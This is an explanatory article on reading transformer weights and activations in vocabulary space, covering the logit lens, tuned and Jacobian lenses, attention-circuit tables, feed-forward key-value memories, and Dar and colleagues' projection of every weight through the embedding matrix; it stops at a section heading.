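# Guy Dar's embedding-space analysis of transformers and its relation to the logit lens and earlier work

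## How a transformer turns vectors into words, and the logit lens

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, proposed a way to interpret the trained weights of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind GPT and most other language models. Their method translates each weight vector or matrix into scores over the model's vocabulary, so that a person can read the highest-scoring words. It doesn't require running the model on any text. They worked mostly with GPT-2 medium, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

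### From words to vectors and back

A transformer language model has a fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces, called *vocabulary items*. GPT-2 has 50,257 of them. The model receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, each an occurrence of one item, so a text containing "the" twice has two tokens of the same item.

A transformer represents each token internally as a vector of d numbers, called the *hidden state*. In the largest GPT-2, d is 1,600. The *embedding matrix* E has d rows and one column for each vocabulary item. To get the first hidden state, the model looks up the token's column in E and adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the text.

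The hidden state then passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest GPT-2. Each layer computes a change and adds it to what was already there:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state that enters layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the layer's contribution. The hidden state is a running sum, which researchers call the *residual stream*. A layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

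A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. It has several *attention heads*, each of which gives a weight to every token up to the current one, then adds a weighted sum of vectors from those tokens to the stream. (So $F_\ell$ also depends on the earlier tokens, which the formula omits for readability.) The feed-forward part handles one token at a time. It consists of neurons, each with a vector of input weights and a vector of output weights. The better the hidden state matches the input weights, the more of the output vector the neuron adds to the stream.

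After the last layer the model turns the vector back into words:

$$\text{logits} = \text{LayerNorm}(h_{\text{final}})\,E$$

LayerNorm shifts and rescales the d numbers to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned adjustment to each coordinate. Multiplying the result by E gives each vocabulary item a score, called a *logit*, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Each logit is the dot product of the vector with one item's column of E, so an item scores high when its column points the same way as the vector. Below, *projection* means this multiplication by E. GPT-2 has *tied embeddings*, meaning it uses the same table E for both input and output. Some other models have a separate output table, usually written $W_U$.

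E connects two spaces that have both been called "embedding space". Dar and colleagues use the name for the space with one coordinate per vocabulary item, while nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, uses it for the d-dimensional space of hidden states. From here on, the first is called *vocabulary space* and the second the space of hidden states.

The entries of E, and of the matrices inside the attention and feed-forward parts, are *weights*. Training fixes these, and they stay the same for every input. Hidden states and logits are *activations*, which the model computes anew for each text. Dar and colleagues project weights, whereas nostalgebraist's older logit lens projects activations.

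### The logit lens

The final step of the model, normalise and multiply by E, works on any vector of d numbers, and the output of every layer is such a vector. In August 2020 nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, tried it on the middle layers of GPT-2. Unrolling the running sum makes it clear what the trick assumes. For any layer $\ell$, the model's actual logits are

$$\text{LayerNorm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big)\,E$$

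and the logit lens, in the formulation of Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, sets the sum to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,E$$

In other words, pretend that all the remaining layers add nothing, and see which words the model would then predict. The normalisation stays in because the last step of the model expects a normalised vector. (In the original plots nostalgebraist normalised the layer outputs but left out the learned adjustment that follows.)

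One of the test texts was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the earliest layers, the top-ranked token was sometimes nonsense. Later layers produced what nostalgebraist calls shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses, though not every token went through all these phases. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", earlier layers ranked "oreceptor" first, and later layers ranked the correct "oregressive" first. After "model with 175", the top token was "million" in some layers, but the model's final prediction was a comma; the correct token was "billion". By the middle layers, the final prediction usually ranked near the top, even where it was not yet first.

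In nostalgebraist's results, the projected distribution was already closer to the final output than to the input after the first layer, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This was unexpected because, with tied embeddings, projecting a token's own embedding gives back roughly that token. One would therefore expect the early layers to resemble the input and later layers to shift gradually toward the output.

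In a copying test, the text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and soon after repeated "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word reached the top of the projected scores only in the last few layers. The earlier layers must have carried some representation of the word in a form the lens did not detect.

In an addendum, nostalgebraist softened the claim that inputs vanish. Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, had suggested comparing each layer with the input instead of the output. KL divergence is not symmetric and is not a distance, so it was misleading to picture a hidden state jumping away from the input and then moving smoothly toward the output. Measured from the input, the jump after the first layer was far smaller. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, which is far from the top but still much better than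 random. The first "plasma" in the copying test kept its rank very well. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT", which were also first occurrences in the other text, did not fit this guess well.

### Why it works at all

The architecture doesn't guarantee that a middle layer's hidden state makes sense when multiplied by E. To show this, nostalgebraist describes a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes, except that every layer first rotates its incoming vector arbitrarily. Rotation loses no information, and later weights can compensate for it, so the predictions are identical. But the hidden states no longer line up with the columns of E, so the logit lens returns noise.

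Residual connections and weight decay make such a model unlikely. With a residual connection, each layer adds to its input, so it can easily learn to leave the vector unchanged, and a direction that means something at one layer tends to keep its meaning at the next unless there is a reason for it to change. Weight decay penalises the squared size of the weights, so one big change adds more to the penalty than many small ones. If ten layers each make a tenth of a change, the total penalty is ten times one hundredth, which is a tenth of the penalty for one layer making the whole change. Training therefore favours changing the vector a little at every layer.

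These are plausibility arguments, and nostalgebraist acknowledged that they predict smooth change across all layers, which makes the abrupt shift after the first layer harder to explain. Whether projection by E is legible at a given depth therefore has to be checked for each model, and Dar's projection of weights relies on the same regularity. Nostalgebraist also cautioned that the lens gives "some of what is going on, not all of it", since activations can hold information that no list of next-word scores reveals.

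### Drift between layers, and two repairs

The plain logit lens extracts little from some models. nostalgebraist found this for the GPT-Neo models in 2021, and Belrose and colleagues later found it for BLOOM and OPT 125M. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-scoring token was often the input token in more than half of the layers, unlike in GPT-2. Even where the lens's output looked sensible, it could be biased. Averaged over many texts, the lens gave some tokens more probability than the final layer did. For GPT-Neo-2.7B this gap was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a very large Pythia model.

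Belrose and colleagues trace the trouble to two sources. First, the lens formula uses zero in place of what the later layers add. If those layers add something far from zero on average, the final step receives a vector unlike its normal input. Second, the same feature may lie along different directions at different layers, which they call *representational drift*. In Pythia 12B, they found that the further apart two layers were, the less similar the covariances of their hidden states were (which coordinates vary together, and how much). This is a milder version of what happens in the rotating model.

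Their answer, the *tuned lens*, learns a correction for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell A_\ell + b_\ell)\,E$$

The vector $b_\ell$ replaces the missing average contribution, and the matrix $A_\ell$ maps the layer's directions to those of the final layer. Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the lens output matches the model's final distribution as closely as possible. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens consistently predicted the next token better than the logit lens.

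Because the tuned lens's correction is trained to match the final answer, it may predict that answer from early clues instead of describing what the hidden state contains at that point. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this happening in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They also found that the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect in roughly the first third of the network. The lens's advantage there came only from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

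Their own proposal, published in July 2026, is the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. It asks a causal question: if the hidden state at this layer changed slightly, how would the final hidden states change? A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that answers this for one prompt and one pair of positions, and the lens uses an average:

$$J_\ell = \underset{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompts}}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell J_\ell^{\top})\,E\big)$$

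The average covers a thousand prompts, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards, so it includes effects on words well beyond the next one. Here E is whatever output table the model has. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

One of their prompts has the answer "red", which the model reaches through the intermediate concept Mars. Projecting through $J_\ell$ gave "color" in the earlier readable layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but gave fragments such as "vah" in the lower layers. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from about 38% of the way through the network. In each of six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, the J-lens recovered that concept most reliably. The tuned lens was the least reliable.

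It is less clear that the gain comes from undoing drift, as Gurnee and colleagues say it does. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviewed their paper at Anthropic's invitation. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he notes that in the paper's own ablations, the variants restricted to a single token position beat the logit lens only mildly. He attributes the rest of the measured gap to the future tokens. If he is right, much of the logit lens's shortfall comes from predicting only the next word, and less from its coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues do report that, judged by eye, even the single-position version is better in earlier layers.

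Early layers are also hard to read with the J-lens. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a mathematical reason. If hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best straight-line fit from a layer to the average of the final states that follow. Real hidden states are not Gaussian and the remaining layers are not linear, and in Qwen3-8B the errors from both grew with distance from the output. *R-Lens*, a follow-up post, changed how the derivatives pass backwards through the network, to limit the build-up of error. On the token "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, the changed lens produced "basketball" at layer 4, while the J-lens did not produce it until layer 20. This indicates that at least some of the early "nonsense" comes from the J-lens itself. The change brought no gain on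 the smallest models tested.

### The Jacobian lens on GPT-2

The J-lens's clearest failure so far was also on small models. An independent tester fitted it to GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, then compared how highly it and the logit lens ranked the word the model went on to predict. The logit lens ranked that word higher at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. At the remaining layer, the J-lens ranked it one place higher. Fitting the J-lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made no real difference. It also did worse than the logit lens at predicting the next five tokens.

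Gurnee and colleagues would expect the first of these results. In their own comparison, the J-lens was the worst of the three at matching the model's next-token distribution, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. They call this "a feature rather than a defect" because they built the lens to expose intermediate steps. The result on later tokens is harder to dismiss, since the Jacobian averages over effects on later tokens. But the test didn't measure how well the lens finds intermediate concepts, which is its purpose. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial, tested this in a small open model with prompts from the Anthropic paper, and the J-lens beat the logit lens on all six sets.

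A research engineer's post, *Anthropic's J-Lens*, confirms the next-token deficit on GPT-2 medium and suggests a cause: a few dominant directions in the Jacobian have about ten times the gain of the residual pathway and push grammar and punctuation to the top. Replacing $J_\ell$ with $J_\ell + \lambda I$ repaired the scores at every layer. Part of that improvement is automatic, because LayerNorm discards overall scale and the corrected lens therefore approaches the logit lens as λ grows. The only result this doesn't explain is at layer 12, where the mixture scored 0.294 and the logit lens 0.275, on one metric and with samples as small as 32 in places.

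Plain multiplication by E may just be hard to improve on for GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues, who documented the logit lens's failures on other models, acknowledge that it works reasonably well on GPT-2, and Dar and colleagues draw most of their evidence from that model.

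## Two earlier ways of reading weights: attention circuits and feed-forward values

The logit lens works only while the model is processing a text. Two groups instead multiplied the weights by the embedding matrix, which requires no text. Researchers at Anthropic did this for attention heads in 2021, and a team that included Mor Geva, who later worked with Dar, did it for feed-forward layers in 2022. Dar and colleagues extended both methods.

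### Splitting an attention head in two

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues tried to fully reverse-engineer very small transformers. These models had at most two layers, usually with 12 attention heads each, and no feed-forward parts.

In the usual description, an attention head has four weight matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, turn each token's hidden state into three short vectors called the query, the key and the value (64 numbers each in most of these models, compared with 768 for the hidden state). The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives an attention score. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the head uses those weights to average the values. The fourth matrix, $W_O$, turns the average into a vector as long as the hidden state, which the head adds to the residual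 stream.

Elhage and colleagues regrouped these steps. Write $h_i$ for the hidden state of token i, as a column, and $A_{ij}$ for the weight that token i gives to token j. Then, leaving out a constant scale factor,

$$\text{score}_{ij} = (W_Q h_i)^\top (W_K h_j) = h_i^\top W_{QK}\, h_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V h_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, h_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

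A head's query and key matrices act only as a product, the QK matrix, which determines where the head attends. Its value and output matrices likewise act only as a product, the OV matrix, which determines what the head writes once it attends there. If two tokens attend to the same earlier token with equal weight, it contributes the same vector to both. Nobody computes attention with the combined matrices, because multiplying by two 768-by-768 matrices is much slower than using the head's short query, key and value vectors, but the result is identical.

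The entries of $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ have no meaning by themselves because, as with the rotated model in the previous section, entirely different numbers could give the same predictions. Elhage and colleagues interpreted each matrix by multiplying it on both sides by the embedding or unembedding matrix, so that each entry of the result corresponds to a pair of tokens.

### Two tables over the vocabulary

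In a one-layer model this takes one substitution. The head's input is just the token's embedding, $h_j = W_E t_j$. Here $W_E$ is the embedding matrix E, and $t_j$ is a column of zeros with a single 1 at the position of the token's vocabulary item. (These models add position information inside the queries and keys, so it never enters the stream.) Leaving position aside, the attention score becomes

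$$t_i^\top \big(W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E\big)\, t_j$$

and the logits at token i become

$$W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_a \sum_j A^a_{ij}\, \big(W_U W^a_{OV} W_E\big)\, t_j$$

where a runs over the heads and $W_U$ is the output table, which is the transpose of E if the model has tied embeddings. Both bracketed products have one row and one column per vocabulary item. An entry of $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ is the score that one item gives to another when the first is the current token and the second came earlier. An entry of $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ is the amount by which attending fully to one item raises or lowers the logit of another. The remaining term, $W_U W_E$, skips the heads and depends only on the current token. It can encode that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and little more than that kind of thing.

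If we ignore position, these tables are exact, because the only step between the embeddings and the logits that isn't a matrix multiplication is the softmax inside A. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model. The first records all the attention weights, and the second reuses them as fixed numbers, which makes its logits a linear function of the tokens.

LayerNorm complicates this less than one might expect. The LayerNorm before the head can be applied to each column of $W_E$ in advance. The one before the output multiplies all the logits at one position by a common factor, and its other parts fold into $W_U$ and a constant. Leaving out position matters more, because a few heads in the one-layer models attended mostly by position, for instance to the current or previous token, and a table of vocabulary items doesn't show that.

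Elhage and colleagues discuss the logit lens and say they make a similar observation about the residual stream. But they decided that the stream was the wrong thing to study because it is a sum of contributions from many heads and neurons. Instead, they multiplied out the weights to see how each head or neuron connects to the logits.

### Skip-trigrams

An entry in the QK table and an entry in the OV table can share the same earlier token. Together they link that token, the current token, and a next token whose logit changes. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern a *skip-trigram*, because any amount of text can lie between the first token and the other two. In one of their examples, "Israel … K" is followed by "nes", as in Knesset, the name of Israel's parliament. Other skip-trigrams come from the way the vocabulary splits words. " Ralph" with a leading space is often a single token, while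 "Ralph" without the space becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

The two-table form also causes a particular mistake. A head stores a skip-trigram as a product, $f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$, where a is the earlier token, b the current one and c the next. It cannot make c depend on b. If a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such bugs by reading the tables, though they did not measure how much the bugs worsen the model's predictions. Reading weights is useful here because the tables show the cause of errors like "keep … at mind", which would baffle someone who saw only the model's outputs.

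Even exact tables are hard to read. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 items, each has around 2.5 billion entries. An entry can be near zero just because another head already has the same effect, and QK entries for different current tokens aren't comparable. Softmax also makes the weight on one earlier token depend on the scores of all the others, as Elhage and colleagues mention in a footnote. If "keep" gets a score of 3 and the text also contains a token with a score of 8, "keep" receives less than 1% of the attention, and its skip-trigrams have almost no effect. So even apart from position, which the tables leave out, they can't be read as a list of independent rules, because which entries matter depends on which tokens appear together.

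### Heads that copy

Most of the large entries Elhage and colleagues looked at showed copying, where a head attends to a token and raises that token's logit. To count copying heads without reading billions of entries, they used eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a nonzero vector v that M only scales, so $Mv = \lambda v$, where λ is the eigenvalue. When M is a head's OV table, v is a mixture of vocabulary items, for example all plural words. A positive λ means that attending to that mixture raises its logits. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, which agreed with what the researchers saw in the tables.

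They warn that the test is not proof. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, yet a head with this table would lower the logit of the second item whenever it attended to that item. What does hold is that the eigenvalues sum to the same total as the diagonal, and the diagonal contains each item's effect on itself. A head with positive eigenvalues therefore copies on average, but perhaps not for every item.

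### What a second layer changes

A head in the second layer no longer receives plain embeddings. Its input is the embedding plus whatever the first-layer heads wrote:

$$h_i = W_E t_i + \sum_a \sum_k A^a_{ik}\, W^a_{OV} W_E\, t_k$$

Substituting this into $h_i^\top W_{QK} h_j$ turns the score into a sum of products, or *paths*. With 12 heads in the first layer, $h_i$ and $h_j$ each have 13 terms, so there are 169 paths. Only one is the old table $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$. All the others contain first-layer attention weights, which change with the text, so no single table over the vocabulary gives the score any more.

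The best-known case is the *induction head*, a second-layer head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. In the first layer, a head at "Potter" attends one token back and writes information about "Harry" into the stream there. In the second layer, a head at the later "Harry" matches its query against that information, attends to "Potter", and raises the logit of "Potter". The matching happens in the path

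$$t_i^\top \big(W_E^\top W_{QK}\, W^a_{OV} W_E\big)\, t_{j-1}$$

which connects the current token to the one *before* the attended token. Someone who read only the old table for this head would miss its main function. Elhage and colleagues checked the account in two ways. The matrix in this path and the OV table both had strongly positive eigenvalues in all of the induction heads, as matching and copying require. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics could not help.

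The logits now have 169 paths as well. One runs straight from the embedding to the output, 24 go through a single head, and 144 go through a pair of heads. When Elhage and colleagues removed the paths through pairs from their two-layer model, its predictions got only slightly worse. That may not hold for larger models, and the number of possible paths multiplies with every layer. The researchers later corrected an error in their code that had hidden some of the interaction between heads. Two of the induction heads also relied on a second first-layer head, which attended to the last several tokens.

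The larger gap is that Elhage and colleagues left the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in a standard transformer, out of their main analysis. They call this a major weakness. A neuron is nonlinear, so one cannot multiply straight through it as one can through a head with fixed attention weights. In an appendix, they suggest multiplying a neuron's output weights by $W_U$ to get its direct effect on every logit. They had made little progress with this because they found most neurons hard to interpret.

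### Feed-forward layers as keys and values

A year earlier, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, had proposed a way to think about these neurons. They call a neuron's input weights its *key*, $k_i$, and its output weights its *value*, $v_i$. (These are fixed weights, unlike an attention head's keys and values, which the model computes from the text.) For a hidden state x, the neuron computes a coefficient $m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$, where f is the nonlinear function, and the layer adds up the values:

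$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i = \sum_i m_i\, v_i$$

This is the ordinary formula for the layer, written neuron by neuron and without the bias terms. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had already noticed that the layer resembles a memory looked up by key, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge. Geva's group wanted to know what the memory held.

To interpret the keys, they sampled 160 of the 65,536 in their model, a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. For each one, a graduate student looked at the 25 text fragments that activated it most. Every sampled key had at least one recognisable pattern, such as fragments ending in the word "substitutes" (in a low layer) or fragments about TV shows (in the top layer).

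That result is weaker than it sounds, because a pattern counted if it covered just three of the 25 fragments. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a stricter standard to a newer model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. One of the researchers judged 50 neurons by the ten texts that activated each most, and found no clear pattern for 36 of them. The result was similar for sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into more interpretable parts. Of 50 such parts, 35 had no clear pattern. Ye and colleagues conclude that the neurons are a strong baseline for such methods, but the results also suggest that both are hard to interpret.

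For the values, Geva and colleagues first multiplied each value vector by the output embedding and took the top word, which required no text. They then compared this word with the actual next word for the text fragment that most activated the neuron's key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. The projection assumes that every layer uses the same space as the output. Geva and colleagues call this assumption naïve and suggest that it may not hold for the lower layers.

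### Static scores and dynamic coefficients

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, took the values further. Let $e_w$ be the column of E for a word w. Before the feed-forward layer acts, projection gives w the score $e_w \cdot x$. Afterwards the score is

$$e_w \cdot \Big(x + \sum_i m_i v_i\Big) = e_w \cdot x + \sum_i m_i\,(e_w \cdot v_i)$$

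Each neuron adds the product of two numbers to the score of a word w. The *static score* $e_w \cdot v_i$ depends only on the weights, so one can compute it for every word without running the model. The *dynamic coefficient* $m_i$ depends on the text and is the same for every word. Since softmax exponentiates the scores, each neuron multiplies the unnormalised probability of w by $\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$. If the static score is 0.5 and the coefficient is 2, the factor is e, or about 2.7.

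Ranking the vocabulary by static score therefore shows which words a neuron promotes relative to others, but how strongly it promotes them depends on the text. The text can also reverse the ranking, because GPT-2's nonlinear function can produce slightly negative coefficients. Geva and colleagues found that neurons with negative coefficients were sometimes among the ten most influential in a GPT-2 layer.

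The derivation leaves out LayerNorm, as Elhage and colleagues mostly do. To check whether this matters, Geva and colleagues projected GPT-2's value vectors with and without applying LayerNorm first. The two lists of top 30 words overlapped by 64.5% on average (shared words as a fraction of all words in either list), so the themes mostly stay the same, though a fair number of individual words change.

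Both Geva papers project the hidden state itself, which is the same basic operation as the logit lens. Neither cites nostalgebraist's post. The 2022 paper credits the 2020 paper for this step and cites Elhage and colleagues for the view of the hidden state as a stream that layers update. The texts don't show that the logit lens influenced either paper.

### Do the top words share a theme?

To find out, Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for patterns in the top 30 words of individual value vectors. They drew ten vectors at random from each layer of two models, which gave 160 from the same Wikipedia model as before, now called WikiLM, and 120 from the 12-layer GPT-2. A pattern had to cover at least four of the 30 words. One GPT-2 vector had "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi" among its top words, and another had "which, whose, Which, whom, where, who, wherein".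 For comparison, the students also annotated randomly generated vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones.

| Share of top words that fit a concept | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single value vectors | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole-layer outputs, not counting stopwords | 19.7% | 11.8% |
| Whole-layer outputs, counting stopwords | 39.4% | 46% |

(Counting stopwords, meaning very common words such as "the", along with punctuation, raises the GPT-2 figure for single vectors only to 37%.)

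The totals understate the gap between real and random vectors. WikiLM's vocabulary is full of names, and some lists of names seem to share a theme by chance. The students found no concepts based on meaning or grammar in WikiLM's random vectors. In GPT-2, 24.9% of the top words of real vectors belonged to a concept based on meaning, compared with 4% for random vectors. Geva and colleagues think these figures are too low, because people miss patterns in word fragments and rare words. Still, almost two-thirds of GPT-2's top words fitted no concept.

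Unlike in the 2020 study, the readable vectors came from all layers, including the low ones. The two results are compatible because the earlier test required the exact next word, while this one required only a shared theme. For example, a low-layer neuron might promote food words in general without predicting any particular one.

Whole-layer outputs did much worse. With stopwords excluded, their top words fitted a concept less often than those of random vectors. But the whole output is what the layer adds to the hidden state. In WikiLM, a typical text activates hundreds of neurons per layer, and the earlier paper found that in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single value vector. The sum of several hundred vectors may be hard to read even if each vector is fairly readable. A list of top words per neuron is therefore not enough to show what the layer does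 on a given text.

### How the values change a prediction

Geva and colleagues also asked whether neurons mainly raise or lower words' scores. This time using a 24-layer GPT-2, they took the ten neurons with the largest contributions in a layer, measured by the size of the coefficient times the length of the value vector, and recorded the score each gave a particular word. When a word rose to first place and stayed there, the highest of the ten scores averaged 8.5 and the lowest −4.9. When a word fell from first place, the figures were 4.0 and −3.6, and the mean score was close to zero. They conclude that layers work mostly by promoting words, so a word that loses first place has usually been overtaken by others and seldom pushed down. In the last few layers, though, some neurons sharply lowered the leading word's score. The evidence is also limited because the ten neurons typically made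 up only around 5% of the layer's total contribution by the same measure.

If neurons promote concepts, turning some of them up should change what a model writes. Geva and colleagues picked ten value vectors with top words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed their coefficients at 3. This cut GPT-2's toxic continuations from 58.5% to 30.8% on prompts chosen to provoke them, though the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. In WikiLM, they used the most active value vectors to guess when the prediction had stopped changing, then skipped the remaining layers. This reduced computation by 20% on average, with 94.1% accuracy.

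## How Dar's projection translates every weight into vocabulary scores

Geva's group could translate feed-forward values into words because the model adds those vectors to the residual stream, and E turns the stream into words at the end. But more than half of the weights in a GPT-2 layer are never added to the stream. A feed-forward key, for instance, only determines how strongly its neuron fires. Dar and colleagues extended the translation to these weights with one line of algebra and one assumption about hidden states.

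### Weights that write and weights that read

Feed-forward values and the output weights of attention heads write to the stream. If v is one of these vectors, written as a row, its vocabulary scores are vE, as in Geva's work.

Feed-forward keys, and the query, key and value weights of attention heads, read from the stream. The model uses a feed-forward key k only by taking its inner product with the hidden state h. Write h as a row and k as a column, so that the inner product is hk. Now suppose that E′ is a matrix with EE′ = I, where I is the identity matrix. Mathematicians call E′ a *right-inverse* of E, and one exists whenever the columns of E span all d dimensions. Inserting EE′ between h and k changes nothing:

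$$hk = h(EE')k = (hE)(E'k)$$

The logit lens computes the factor hE, which has one score per vocabulary item. E′k also has one number per item, which Dar and colleagues treat as the key's vocabulary scores. Multiplying the two scores for each word and adding up the results over the whole vocabulary gives the neuron's input. A neuron whose key scores high on "tea" and "coffee" will tend to fire when the hidden state scores high on them too. The neuron's nonlinear function does not affect this calculation, because it acts on the single number hk after the multiplication.

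(GPT-2 normalises the hidden state before each layer reads it, so h has to stand for the normalised vector. Dar and colleagues apply LayerNorm when they project hidden states but leave it out when they project weights, since they found that this works well in practice.)

An attention score involves two hidden states, so the same trick has to happen on both sides. With hidden states as rows, the QK matrix is $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$, and the score between tokens i and j is

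$$h_i W_{QK} h_j^\top = (h_iE)\,\big(E' W_{QK} E'^\top\big)\,(h_jE)^\top$$

The VO matrix, $W_{VO} = W_V W_O$, reads from one token and writes to another. It therefore needs E′ on the reading side and E on the writing side:

$$h_j W_{VO} E = (h_jE)\,\big(E' W_{VO} E\big)$$

Both bracketed matrices have an entry for every pair of vocabulary items. Dar and colleagues also project smaller pieces of a head. In GPT-2 medium, each head has 64 internal dimensions, so its VO matrix is a sum of 64 terms, each a column of $W_V$ times a row of $W_O$. They call each of these columns and rows a *subhead*. A subhead is a vector of length d, so its projection is a single list of 50,257 scores.

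| Weight | Exact projection | Projection used in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward value v | $vE$ | $vE$ |
| Attention output subhead o | $oE$ | $oE$ |
| Feed-forward key k | $E'k$ | $E^\top k$ |
| Query, key or value subhead w | $E'w$ | $E^\top w$ |
| QK matrix | $E'W_{QK}E'^\top$ | $E^\top W_{QK}E$ |
| VO matrix | $E'W_{VO}E$ | $E^\top W_{VO}E$ |

In practice, Dar and colleagues replace E′ with the transpose of E, for reasons explained below. They therefore score every vector the same way, by its inner product with each word's column of E.

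Subheads should be interpreted more cautiously than the other rows of the table. If we replace $W_V$ with $W_V R$ and $W_O$ with $R^{-1}W_O$, where $R$ is any invertible 64-by-64 matrix, the VO matrix stays the same and the head behaves identically, but its value and output subheads can be completely different. Elhage and colleagues warn that it doesn't really make sense to study the individual coordinates of queries, keys or values, because nothing in the architecture encourages features to align with them. Neurons are different, since the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Subheads could still turn out to be readable in a particular model, but that would be a result of how it was trained.

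Vocabulary scores remove a similar arbitrariness for everything else in the table. Rotating the whole residual stream and E with it would change all the raw weights, but not the inner product of a key with a word's column of E, because the key and the column rotate together. This is why Dar calls vocabulary space "canonical and stable", and why he and his colleagues use it to compare separately trained models.

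### An example with three words

In an example with a vocabulary of three words and hidden states of two numbers, the columns of E are cat (1, 0), dog (0.8, 0.6) and car (0, −1). The hidden state is h = (0, −2) and the key is k = (0, −1). Both point in the same direction as "car", and their inner product is 2.

E has many right-inverses here, because three words are more than enough to span two dimensions. The usual choice is the Moore–Penrose *pseudo-inverse*, $E^+ = E^\top(EE^\top)^{-1}$. The table compares it with the plain transpose:

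| | cat | dog | car | Product with hE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, $hE$ | 0 | −1.2 | 2 | |
| Key, pseudo-inverse | 0.24 | −0.30 | 0.82 | 2 |
| Key, transpose | 0 | −0.6 | 1 | 2.72 |

With the pseudo-inverse, the sum over words is 0 × 0.24 + (−1.2) × (−0.30) + 2 × 0.82 = 2, exactly the true value. With the transpose it is 0 + 0.72 + 2 = 2.72. The error arises because the transpose is not a right-inverse of this E. The product

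$$EE^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 1.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

should be the identity matrix, or at least a multiple of it, and it is neither.

The two lists of scores also mean different things. The pseudo-inverse scores are the amounts of each word vector that add up to the key, so 0.24 of cat, minus 0.30 of dog, plus 0.82 of car gives (0, −1). Cat is included only to cancel the sideways part of dog. The transpose scores measure how well the key matches each word separately, so cat, which is at right angles to the key, scores 0. Someone who wants to know what the key responds to would probably find the transpose more useful, even though its total is wrong.

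### Why the paper uses the transpose

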